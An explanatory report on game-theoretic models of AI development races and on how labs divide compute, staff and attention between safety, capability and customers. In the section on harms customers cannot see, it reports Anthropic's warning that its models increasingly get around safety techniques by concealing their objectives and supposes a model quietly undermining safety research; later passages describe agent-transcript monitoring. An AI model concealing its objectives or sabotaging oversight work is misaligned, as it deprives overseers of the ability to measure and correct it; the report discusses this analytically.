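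In the model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, they can be safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners (µ = 10), the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

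### Removing the cliff

A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, traces the race to the bottom to a "cliff" in the payoffs, where a tiny extra risk buys the entire prize. The post replaces the cliff with odds that change smoothly. A contestant should then move resources from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in its chance of building a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if its rival wins.

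Suppose two labs are equally careful, and each values a rival's safe AI at 80 percent of its own. The relative loss, which is the share of expected value a lab loses if its rival wins instead, is then 0.2. A change that lowers a lab's chance of building a safe AI by 1 percent is worth making only if it raises its chance of winning by more than 5 percent. If the rival is much more careful, the relative loss can be negative, and the lab should put more into safety because it would rather lose. If even the smallest lead guarantees victory, a lab just behind can be certain of winning by cutting safety very slightly, so it almost always does.

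One commenter on the post argues that the cliff also explains why information is dangerous in the 2013 model. Ignorance about rivals blurs the cliff. If nobody can be sure who will win, and runners-up still capture a lot of value, the odds are already smooth and more information would not necessarily do harm. Another commenter thinks most of the pressure comes from hundreds of short races, because labs earn money and attract staff by having slightly stronger models now. Smoothing the odds of the final race would do little to reduce this pressure.

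### The same resources in more hands

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts the balance from safety towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

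A much simpler invented race reproduces these results. Equal firms share a fixed pool of resources. AGI would take a year on average if the whole pool went to speed, and four years if a quarter did. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. If the winner put 25 percent of its budget into speed, its AGI has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

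| Firms sharing the pool | Speed's share of the pool, and the chance of catastrophe, if each firm chooses alone | The same, if they choose one share together | Expected value of AGI to each racing firm when it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 76.8 |
| 2 | 21% | 9% | 18.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 7% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 6% | −8.5 |

As the number of firms grows, the gap between the racing equilibrium and the joint optimum widens. When racing, each firm spends more on speed because it has more rivals to overtake. If the firms acted together, they would spend less as their number grew, because more of them would stand to lose 100 while there would still be only one prize.

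With four firms, each expects 18.3 from its chance of a safe win and −26.8 from the danger of a catastrophe. Yet a firm would do worse by leaving the race, because it would lose its chance of the prize and still suffer if one of the other three caused a catastrophe. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school. The size of a catastrophe does not deter a firm that faces it whether it races or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush to invest and deploy at an expected loss.

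### When bigger budgets help

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

In the invented race, a firm cares about speed partly because it wants to win and partly because its speed affects when AGI arrives, whoever builds it. With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so discounting the future gives them a reason to hurry, but with four it isn't, so discounting gives them a reason to wait. Bigger budgets weaken both of these reasons, because when AGI is close anyway, one firm's choice hardly changes the date.

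With three firms, the motive disappears and the size of the budget does not affect the chance of catastrophe. If a regulator cut every firm's resources to a tenth, that chance would rise from 21.4 to 23.9 percent with two firms, stay at 25 percent with three, and fall from 26.8 to 25.6 percent with four.

These changes are small, and they leave out the benefit of delay in Gan's model, where safety knowledge builds up over time. They also rest on the assumption that a firm's risk depends on the fraction of its budget it spends on safety. If the risk depended instead on the total amount of safety work, extra resources would do more good and lower the risk with three firms too.

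A limit on compute can have opposite effects on safety depending on the industry's size. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and capability.

### New labs with their own chips

A fixed pool of compute describes a merger or a break-up well, but a new company may buy chips that no existing lab would have used. In Gan's race, each new lab brings as much compute as the others already have. The first four columns below assume that, for any pace that all labs share, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are, so with four labs, each lab's models account for a quarter of it. The hurdle is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a lab will accept a month's delay.

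| Labs | Share of all compute in capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle | Hurdle if danger is fixed per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In Gan's model, each added lab gives the others one more rival to win the prize from, and each lab takes a smaller part of the danger into account. Four labs put everything into capability research except the 5 percent reserved for safety. Gan assumes the share for three labs and derives the other shares from it.

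The last column drops the assumption that total danger stays the same. Each lab's models are now as dangerous as they were with three labs, however many others there are. With Gan's other figures, the hurdle for N labs becomes

0.75% + 22.5% × (1 − 1/N) × 3/(3 + N).

Each lab's research share is highest with three labs. In a larger industry, each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so its existing business makes up more of what it stands to lose, and a small improvement in its odds is worth less. Five labs face the same hurdle as two and therefore choose the same research share, but with five sources of danger instead of two, the total hazard is two and a half times as large. Gan finds that the total risk rises with every lab added, from one to five, even though each lab in a crowded industry can be more careful than it would be in an industry of three.

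### When more rivals bring restraint

More competitors can reduce the danger if the danger depends only on the least cautious one. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in a ratio contest for a prize, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the player with the loosest restrictions passes an unknown threshold.

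A player that is more cautious than the loosest one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all choose the same restrictions. If the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the lowest equilibrium risk is

1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + v/N)/(rv)],

where N is the number of players, r is the decisiveness of the contest and v is the value of victory to the player that wants it most, as a fraction of its loss in a catastrophe. If v is 0.5 and r is 1, the risk is 9 percent with two players, 8 percent with four and 4 percent with ten. A player that loosens its restrictions endangers itself just as much however many rivals it has. With more rivals, though, a slight advantage is less likely to win the prize. The newcomers add no danger of their own as long as they are no looser than the rest.

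Adding a more reckless player reverses the result. If a third player values victory as much as it fears catastrophe (v = 1), the risk rises from 9 to 14 percent. The original two players loosen their restrictions to match the newcomer, although their preferences have not changed.

Polborn assumes the weakest-link rule, which fits misuse better than accidents. The rule also fits a single technical threshold that would be dangerous for any lab to cross.

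### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Having fewer labs is mostly better in these models when each lab can cause the danger separately. In Gan's first version, a single lab would choose the same pace as three labs under a common rule, because it would have nobody to race and would take into account all the danger it created. But that pace is best only for the labs as a group, and a monopoly would still have no reason to consider harm to outsiders.

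A merger would also concentrate power, a danger that the race models leave out. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging all Western AGI development into one project would probably do net harm, mainly because of this danger. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A small group could more easily keep the best systems for itself, or build secret loyalties into them, and use them to seize control of the country. The project could have checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

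A single project would also be worse for customers, because it would lack competing labs' strong incentive to sell better systems sooner and at lower prices. Forethought counts this as another way of concentrating power, because people without access to very capable AI would have less influence over their own lives. Letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them would restore some of the benefit to customers, but only as long as the project's rules allowed it.

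The authors also doubt that a merger would remove as much racing as the models suggest. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and governments can regulate several labs without merging them. A merged project might also provoke China to speed up. It is also unclear whether a single project would be easier to protect from theft. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them, but it would be a more tempting target.

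Rivals can also compete to be safer. Forethought's examples are labs examining each other's systems, publishing safety research to look responsible, and building safer products for customers who can tell the difference. Tsoy finds that competition generally raises safety spending among firms that buy access to one provider's AI. This finding supports having many businesses that use AI, and is compatible with very few labs building it.

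The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little direct evidence about the labs themselves. It compares the AI market to early commercial airlines, which had high fixed costs and thin margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares low. The report finds the same conditions in the AI market, but adds that labs have a long-term interest in keeping users' trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence about how well these work in the long run.

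A cautious entrant may do more good than an ordinary one. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private labs to slow down. Gan's model suggests that the private labs' response depends on how many labs there are. When one of N equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the commercial prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's existing business. If it is worth less, they speed up. With two labs the condition always holds, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's existing business, and with four, more than eight times.

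## Deployment as a rival claim on compute

The earlier sections mostly left the chips that serve customers out of the contest. Real labs also decide how much compute to use for deployment, so they can expand safety work without cutting capability work by taking chips from deployment. But labs also compete for customers, so deployment can draw chips away from safety just as capability does.

### Revenue that outlives a catastrophe

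Whether deployment crowds out safety depends partly on how a catastrophe would affect revenue. Another small race, invented for illustration and not a published result, shows why. Three labs each divide all their chips among capability, deployment and safety. The capability prize is worth A, and the revenue prize is worth v times A. A ratio contest with r = 1 decides each prize. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe equals the labs' average safety share, and capability is valuable only for winning.

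Suppose first that a catastrophe destroys both prizes. In the racing equilibrium, each lab puts a third of its chips into safety, whatever the size of the revenue prize v. A larger v gives the labs more to fight over but also more to lose, and the two effects cancel out. The chips that labs put into deployment therefore come entirely from capability.

Now suppose the labs collect the revenue and pay it out before any catastrophe can happen. Let s, x and d be the shares of a lab's chips in safety, capability and deployment. When all three labs divide their chips in the same way, a little more of each is worth

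- A/9 in safety,
- 2sA/(9x) in capability, and
- 2vA/(9d) in deployment.

These returns are equal when x = 2s and d = 2v. Since the three shares add up to 1,

s = (1 − 2v)/3.

| Revenue prize as a fraction of the capability prize (v) | Safety share if a catastrophe destroys both prizes | Safety share if revenue is banked | Deployment share if a catastrophe destroys both prizes | Deployment share if revenue is banked |
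|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 27% | 6% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 20% | 11% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the labs devote as many chips to a banked prize worth 20 as to a capability prize worth 100. With banked revenue, they have a 20 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so the capability prize is also worth 20 on average. Each chip moved out of safety makes a catastrophe more likely, which makes the banked money more attractive by comparison and leads the labs to move more chips out of safety. As v approaches one half, the safety share falls towards zero.

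Labs choosing together would put almost all their compute into safety, whether deployment revenue is banked or still at risk, because the contests only decide who gets the prizes. Banked revenue therefore widens the gap between what the labs do and what would be best for them jointly. Adding another contest draws compute away from safety when that contest's own prize is not at risk.

Real revenue falls between the two cases. If half of it is banked and v is 0.2, the safety share is 27 percent. If a catastrophe kills the people who hold banked money, whatever they haven't spent loses its value. The second case therefore best describes investors or managers who expect to cash out and spend the money well before the danger peaks.

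### Customers or capability research

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers whether a regulator who wants a lab to do more safety research should take the compute from capability research or from customers. It compares the two options by how much customers lose under each. The lab starts from Gan's usual split of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The value of services rises with the square root of the compute that customers get, so quadrupling the compute doubles the value.

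Taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking them from customers does not. As in Gan's race, the delay adds both safety knowledge and exposure to dangerous models. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge has more than five times the effect of the extra exposure, so a chip taken from research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a chip taken from customers.

Slower research hurts customers too, because better models reach them later. It also delays the end of the takeoff period, after which capability research no longer needs half the lab's compute. How much that delay matters depends on whether customers could use the freed chips.

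The table, calculated from Gan's figures, shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point of the lab's compute. It starts from a lab that has already raised its safety share to 14.8 percent by taking compute from serving customers, which uses up the 11.5 percent limit if the share stays constant.

| Source of the extra point | Fall in cumulative hazard | Loss to customers, as a share of their takeoff-period services |
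|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 2.1% |
| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.2% |

If customers can use all the chips freed when takeoff ends, their share of compute rises from 35 to 95 percent and the value of their services jumps by 64 percent. Taking chips from capability research would postpone that jump, so taking them from customers now loses less value. If customers can use no more than their original 45 percent, the jump is only 13 percent, and taking chips from capability research loses less. The two losses are equal when customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after takeoff. The next chip should come from customers above this threshold and from capability research below it.

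### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 percent figure is sensitive to some of Gan's assumptions and hardly at all to others.

| Change to one assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute of its own, instead of half | 116% |
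| The value of services rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |
| The value of services rises with the three-quarters power of compute | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% |

A threshold above 95 percent means that taking chips from capability research does less harm than taking them from deployment, even if customers could use every freed chip. This happens when research already has so much compute that losing a little barely slows it, or when most safety learning depends on time rather than chips. It also happens when customers have already given up a lot, because each further chip they lose then hurts them more than the one before.

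The chance of catastrophe at full speed strongly affected the racing results, but it doesn't change the threshold because it scales the benefit of both sources equally. The productivity of safety research matters more. If it falls below about a sixth of Gan's baseline, slowing capability research loses its advantage in reducing danger, because the extra exposure outweighs the extra knowledge.

Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because its accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's analysis, research is the better source once it has more than 64 percent of compute. But the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be lower. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI output responds to its price also favour taking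 the compute from research. They suggest that extra compute quickly becomes less valuable to customers, so they would lose a lot of value if chips that already serve them were taken away.

### Early chips buy more safety

The timing of safety work matters as well as its amount. If the lab keeps its safety share at 14.8 percent throughout the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If it instead puts 25.8 percent of its compute into safety until it is 30 percent of the way to the final capability level, then returns to 5 percent, the chance falls to 52.1 percent, with the same loss to customers. With twelve steps instead of two, the best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of the lab's compute in safety, returns to 5 percent about halfway, and lowers the chance to the 51 percent mentioned earlier.

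Early safety work protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development. Doing safety work early also takes less value away from customers. Over 18 months the lab's compute grows eightfold and each unit becomes ten times as useful to customers, so under Gan's square-root rule the same percentage of compute is worth almost nine times as much to them at the end as at the beginning.

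Waiting would make more sense if stronger models made safety research much more productive. In Gan's model, productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the takeoff period before the lab should increase safety's compute relative to customers'. Economic growth models of existential risk often predict instead that societies put more into safety as they get richer. One reason for the difference is that safety learning in Gan's model depends on the share of compute that safety receives, not the amount. Researchers learn no more per month from five percent of a stock eight times as large than they did from five percent at the start. If learning also grew with the stock of compute, the case for giving safety compute early would be weaker, although knowledge gained early would still protect against more of the danger.

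### A planner without a rival

Gan gets the fall from 75 to 51 percent by solving a single planner's problem. The lab has no aims of its own and obeys a regulator who can see how it uses every chip. The model represents rivals only through the 12-month limit on delays. The result therefore shows what a division of compute could achieve, but it is not evidence that a competing lab would choose that division.

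Competition would give a lab a private reason to avoid each source. A lab that takes chips from capability research loses ground to its rivals, while one that takes them from customers may lose those customers permanently. In the invented race with banked revenue, the labs resist losing customers even though they value their rivals' safety more than their rivals' customers. A lab may therefore be least willing to use the source that harms customers least.

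Anthropic told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and called itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company values another chip in research more than the revenue that chip would earn in deployment. For such a lab, capability competes with safety more strongly than deployment does.

The regulator would also have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tested constant shares under 13 assumptions about this. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capability, choosing without this knowledge raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points, compared with an informed regulator's best choice among the same options. When safety work does advance capability, the increase was up to 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed chips. Safety work causes less delay in those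 cases, so a better-informed regulator could have given it a larger share.

Gan's main case assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, which is the more serious uncertainty. In a version where the danger continues, the constant shares chosen under the same limit leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Even if the danger does end, the best plan Gan found with full use of the freed chips still leaves a 21 percent chance when customers are allowed to lose six times as much service.

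### Safety as a selling point

Deployment can also give labs a reason to do safety work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Tsoy models this argument for the supply chain described earlier, with one provider and several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell.

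A firm counts the sales that a safer model takes from its rivals as a gain, but the industry as a whole doesn't. A firm therefore gains more from lower accident costs than the industry does, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are.

Suppose γ is 0.5, accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety data, and the provider does no extra training. Two competing firms then each use 15 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry. Ten firms each use twice as much as would be best for an industry of ten. But each of the ten uses a third less than each of the two, because its profits are smaller and it has less to gain from cutting costs. In this model, competing firms spend more on safety than they would choose together, but adding competitors can still make each firm's product less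 safe.

The provider's fees capture only part of the benefit of its work, so it can do far less than would be best for the industry. Suppose it bargains on equal terms and charges by subscription, and its data helps each firm in proportion to the square root of the amount. Tsoy's formulas imply that, while the firms are still adding their own training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The products can be just as safe, because the firms make up the difference, but the work costs more in total. With enough firms, the provider does all the safety training itself, because each improvement serves many customers at once.

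Tsoy argues that competition among providers would lower the fees they can charge but leave safety investment the same, as long as firms find it costly to switch. Making the provider liable for accidents could also change safety investment very little if the provider only takes over part of the firms' existing liability, because it passes the cost back to them in higher fees. Additional liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most of the harm, but can lower it if most of the harm is unavoidable, because it makes the whole business less profitable.

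These results differ sharply from those of the race models, partly because Tsoy's firms buy safety training at a fixed price and never have to take compute from another use. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to do so, even if customers were willing to pay for the added safety.

### Harms that customers can see

The ordinary errors in Tsoy's model are frequent enough for a buyer to compare two products over a few thousand conversations. A buyer can't compare two labs' chances of losing control of a model this way, because any record of such failures would come too late to help.

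The invented race can show how much this matters. Keep the revenue banked and v at 0.2, which gave a safety share of 20 percent. Now suppose customers also care about safety, so that a lab's strength in the deployment contest is

(chips serving customers)^(2/3) × (chips in safety)^(1/3).

If the safety work that attracts customers is the same work that prevents a catastrophe, each lab's safety share rises to 33 percent, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises with it. Demand for safety then offsets all the damage from banked revenue.

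But suppose customers reward only visible safety work, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Each lab then puts 13 percent of its chips into visible safety and 20 percent into preventing a catastrophe. Its total safety share is again 33 percent, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is still only 20 percent. Judged by the total alone, the two cases would seem equally safe.

Labs describe some dangers of this hidden kind. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". Customers are unlikely to pay much for a property that the developer itself has trouble measuring. Anthropic also says that its models write much of its code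 and increasingly do its safety research. A model that quietly undermined that work could do great harm without giving a customer a bad answer.

Other harms are visible but don't fall on the customer. A criminal who uses a model to write malware is satisfied with the product, and the victims may never have been the lab's customers. Some buyers want fewer restrictions. According to Nolan, President Trump directed federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

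A lab's statements to investors roughly indicate what it expects customers to reward. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does. He attributes its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to how well its models performed against rivals', which customers can judge for themselves. This is one reader's interpretation of one company, but it fits a market that rewards performance more reliably than protection against rare disasters.

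Insurance could in principle give labs a financial reason to reduce dangers that their customers can't judge. Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they would have good reason to inspect labs closely and charge careless ones more. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that any single insurer, and possibly even the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers also have little reason to charge for harm beyond a policy's limit, because they wouldn't have to pay for it.

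## How compute, people and attention are divided in practice

Gan's scenario assumes that 5 percent of a lab's compute goes to safety research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. That estimate covers only one company and one week.

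### One week at Anthropic

The two percentages have different denominators. Gan counts all of a lab's chips, including those serving customers, while Anthropic counts only the chips it uses for research and development. In Gan's scenario, capability and safety research together take 55 percent of compute, so safety gets about 9 percent of research compute, 1.5 times the share in Anthropic's estimate.

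Converting Anthropic's figure to a share of its total compute requires knowing how much compute goes to research. Safety's share would be about 4.4 percent if research took all of the 73 percent of compute spending that Gan attributes to uses other than serving paying customers, and 3.3 percent if research took 55 percent, as in Gan's scenario.

Even a few percent of Anthropic's compute is a large amount. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the July week was typical of that quarter, and spending was divided in the same proportions as chips, safety research used between $325 million and $430 million of compute in those three months. The upper figure is almost as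 much as the company spent in all of 2023. But with spending growing about fourfold a year, Anthropic would have to quadruple its safety compute every year to keep the share at 6 percent.

News reports differ on what another figure published by Anthropic, 12 percent, measures. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-run research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-run research's share of all research compute, whether the work is on safety or not. The second reading seems more likely, because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. Anyone who quotes 12 percent as safety's share may therefore be doubling the true figure.

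### Work that counts twice

Anthropic called its 6 percent estimate conservative, according to IT之家, because it leaves out research that improves both safety and capability. It also leaves out the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for misuse.

Compute can't always be divided cleanly between safety and capability, because some work serves both. Suppose a team works out why a model invents sources when it can't find an answer. Its fix makes the model more honest, and customers will pay for it too. The lab could record the team's chips as safety, capability or half of each, and defend any of these choices.

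An invented example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. The imaginary company uses 64 of every 100 units of compute for capability research, 4 for research with little or no capability benefit, 4 for misuse classifiers and 21 for customers, and leaves 7 idle. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The table rests on the assumptions that all 4 units of other research are safety work and that 8 of the 64 capability units also improve safety.

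| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research with little or no capability benefit | 4% | 6% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8% | 6% |
| The same research, plus mixed research | 12% | 18% |
| All of these | 16% | 18% |

One company in one week could therefore report a safety share of 4 percent or 18 percent without getting a single number wrong.

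The best rule for classifying work as capability or safety depends on the rule's purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. A company could defeat such a limit by labeling capability research as safety, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability than let capability research go uncounted. They point out that the simplest definition, and one that no company could evade, would count everything a lab does. Counting this broadly is good for restraining capability research, but it understates how much a lab does for safety.

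Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense for their purpose, since such activities barely affect the total, but it would be a mistake in judging safety work, some of which consists of people reading and thinking about what a model wrote. According to IT之家, Anthropic itself warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't measure its share of the effort.

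Deployment and capability also overlap. In Dean and Larsen's example, 2 of the 21 units for customers go to conversations that the company later uses for training, so those units earn revenue today and improve the next model.

### OpenAI's two figures of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligence over four years. The pledge did not cover compute it secured later.

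Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. The table uses the estimate for the end of 2023 to approximate what OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, which puts the promised amount at 0.04 gigawatts.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | 0.04 gigawatts as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 7% |
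| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2% |

The stand-in is rough. OpenAI may have counted chips on order, which would make the promised amount larger. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the share of actual computation would fall faster than the share in the table. Either way, a company that kept this promise in full could have been using a very small share of its compute for alignment within three years.

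OpenAI does not seem to have kept its 20 percent compute pledge. It disbanded the Superalignment team, which was meant to receive the compute, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. Outsiders could not check this at the time because OpenAI did not regularly publish how it divided its compute.

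The other 20 percent figure is more recent and has a different denominator. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about 20 percent. If that work took a tenth of the company's chips, monitoring would need about another 2 percent of the chips. OpenAI told customers that it would not bill them for the monitoring, so the money has to come from elsewhere in the company.

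According to Constantin, OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and run smaller training jobs and evaluations. A pause like this can slow a lab's progress considerably but would barely change its safety share, because many of the chips move from one capability project to another. A lab with a low safety share may therefore still have given up progress for safety.

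### Why researchers move more slowly than chips

A lab can reassign a chip as quickly as it can stop one program and start another, and it can divide its chips in almost any proportion. It can also buy more compute at short notice if it will pay enough. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic blamed its lower margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. Such purchases weaken the assumption that a lab with enough money has a fixed budget, even within a single year.

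People are harder to reassign than compute. An experienced researcher takes years to train and can't switch between unrelated problems every few hours. Moving someone to a new field wastes part of what they know, and a safety team that loses its leaders may stop working well even if most of its members stay.

The available counts of people are older and rougher than the figures for compute. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety worldwide, 600 of them in technical research. That total includes charities and universities as well as labs. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2 percent of all research articles on AI from 2017 to 2022. That share is measured against articles from every academic field that studies AI, so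 it is weak evidence about the frontier labs.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the safety share of each company's publications to test a common belief that Anthropic gives safety the most, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba near the bottom. But according to its introduction, publication counts have only a doubtful connection to how much of a lab's research is about safety, partly because labs keep some work secret. If a lab produces 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year, and publishes all the safety papers but only 20 of the others, half of its publications will be about safety although only a fifth of its papers are.

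Staff moves are also evidence of how labs divide people between safety and other work, although the best-known case dates from 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that departures had reduced the number to about 16. That was a large loss for OpenAI, but it may have been a smaller one for efforts to reduce the shared danger, since Jan Leike, one of those who left, soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. A researcher who moves from one lab's safety team to another's still works on the danger that both labs face, unlike one who switches to capability research.

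Pay can encourage that kind of switch, because many of the skills are the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million while hiring for its superintelligence team. When labs offer this much to people who can build stronger models, those who stay in safety work may give up a great deal of money.

### Chips without people

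Compute and people also depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

AI progress depends on both researchers and the chips they use to test their ideas. Doubling compute alone increases progress by 37 percent, doubling labour alone increases it by 46 percent, and doubling both doubles it. If safety research followed the same pattern, a lab that gave its safety team four times as many chips but no more people would get less than twice as much safety research done, so a pledge of compute would help the team much more if it could also hire.

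The formula can also show why safety might get 6 percent of a lab's research compute but a much larger share of its staff. With these exponents, a lab gets the most capability progress for its money by spending 55 percent of its capability budget on labour and 45 percent on compute. Suppose safety research depends more on people, with invented exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute. If safety has 6 percent of the research compute, it would have about 17 percent of the spending on research labour and 13 percent of all research spending. Real labs may spend far more on compute and less on people than the formula implies, but safety's share of staff would still be larger than its share of compute as long as safety work needs fewer chips per researcher than capability work.

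AI agents are starting to blur the distinction between labour and compute, because they run on chips but Tadepalli's formula counts their work as labour. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, where "led" means that the AI did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. If agents can do safety research well, a lab can expand its safety research within hours by giving it more chips, and the share of compute spent on safety becomes a better measure of safety effort than it was when people did nearly all the work.

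Human attention doesn't expand with compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for a closer look and passes only the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to people. Computers handle the rest, so whether people see the most urgent transcripts depends on how well the software ranks them. Adding chips would let the company flag more transcripts but wouldn't give its staff more hours to read them.

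### Rewards for what leaders can measure

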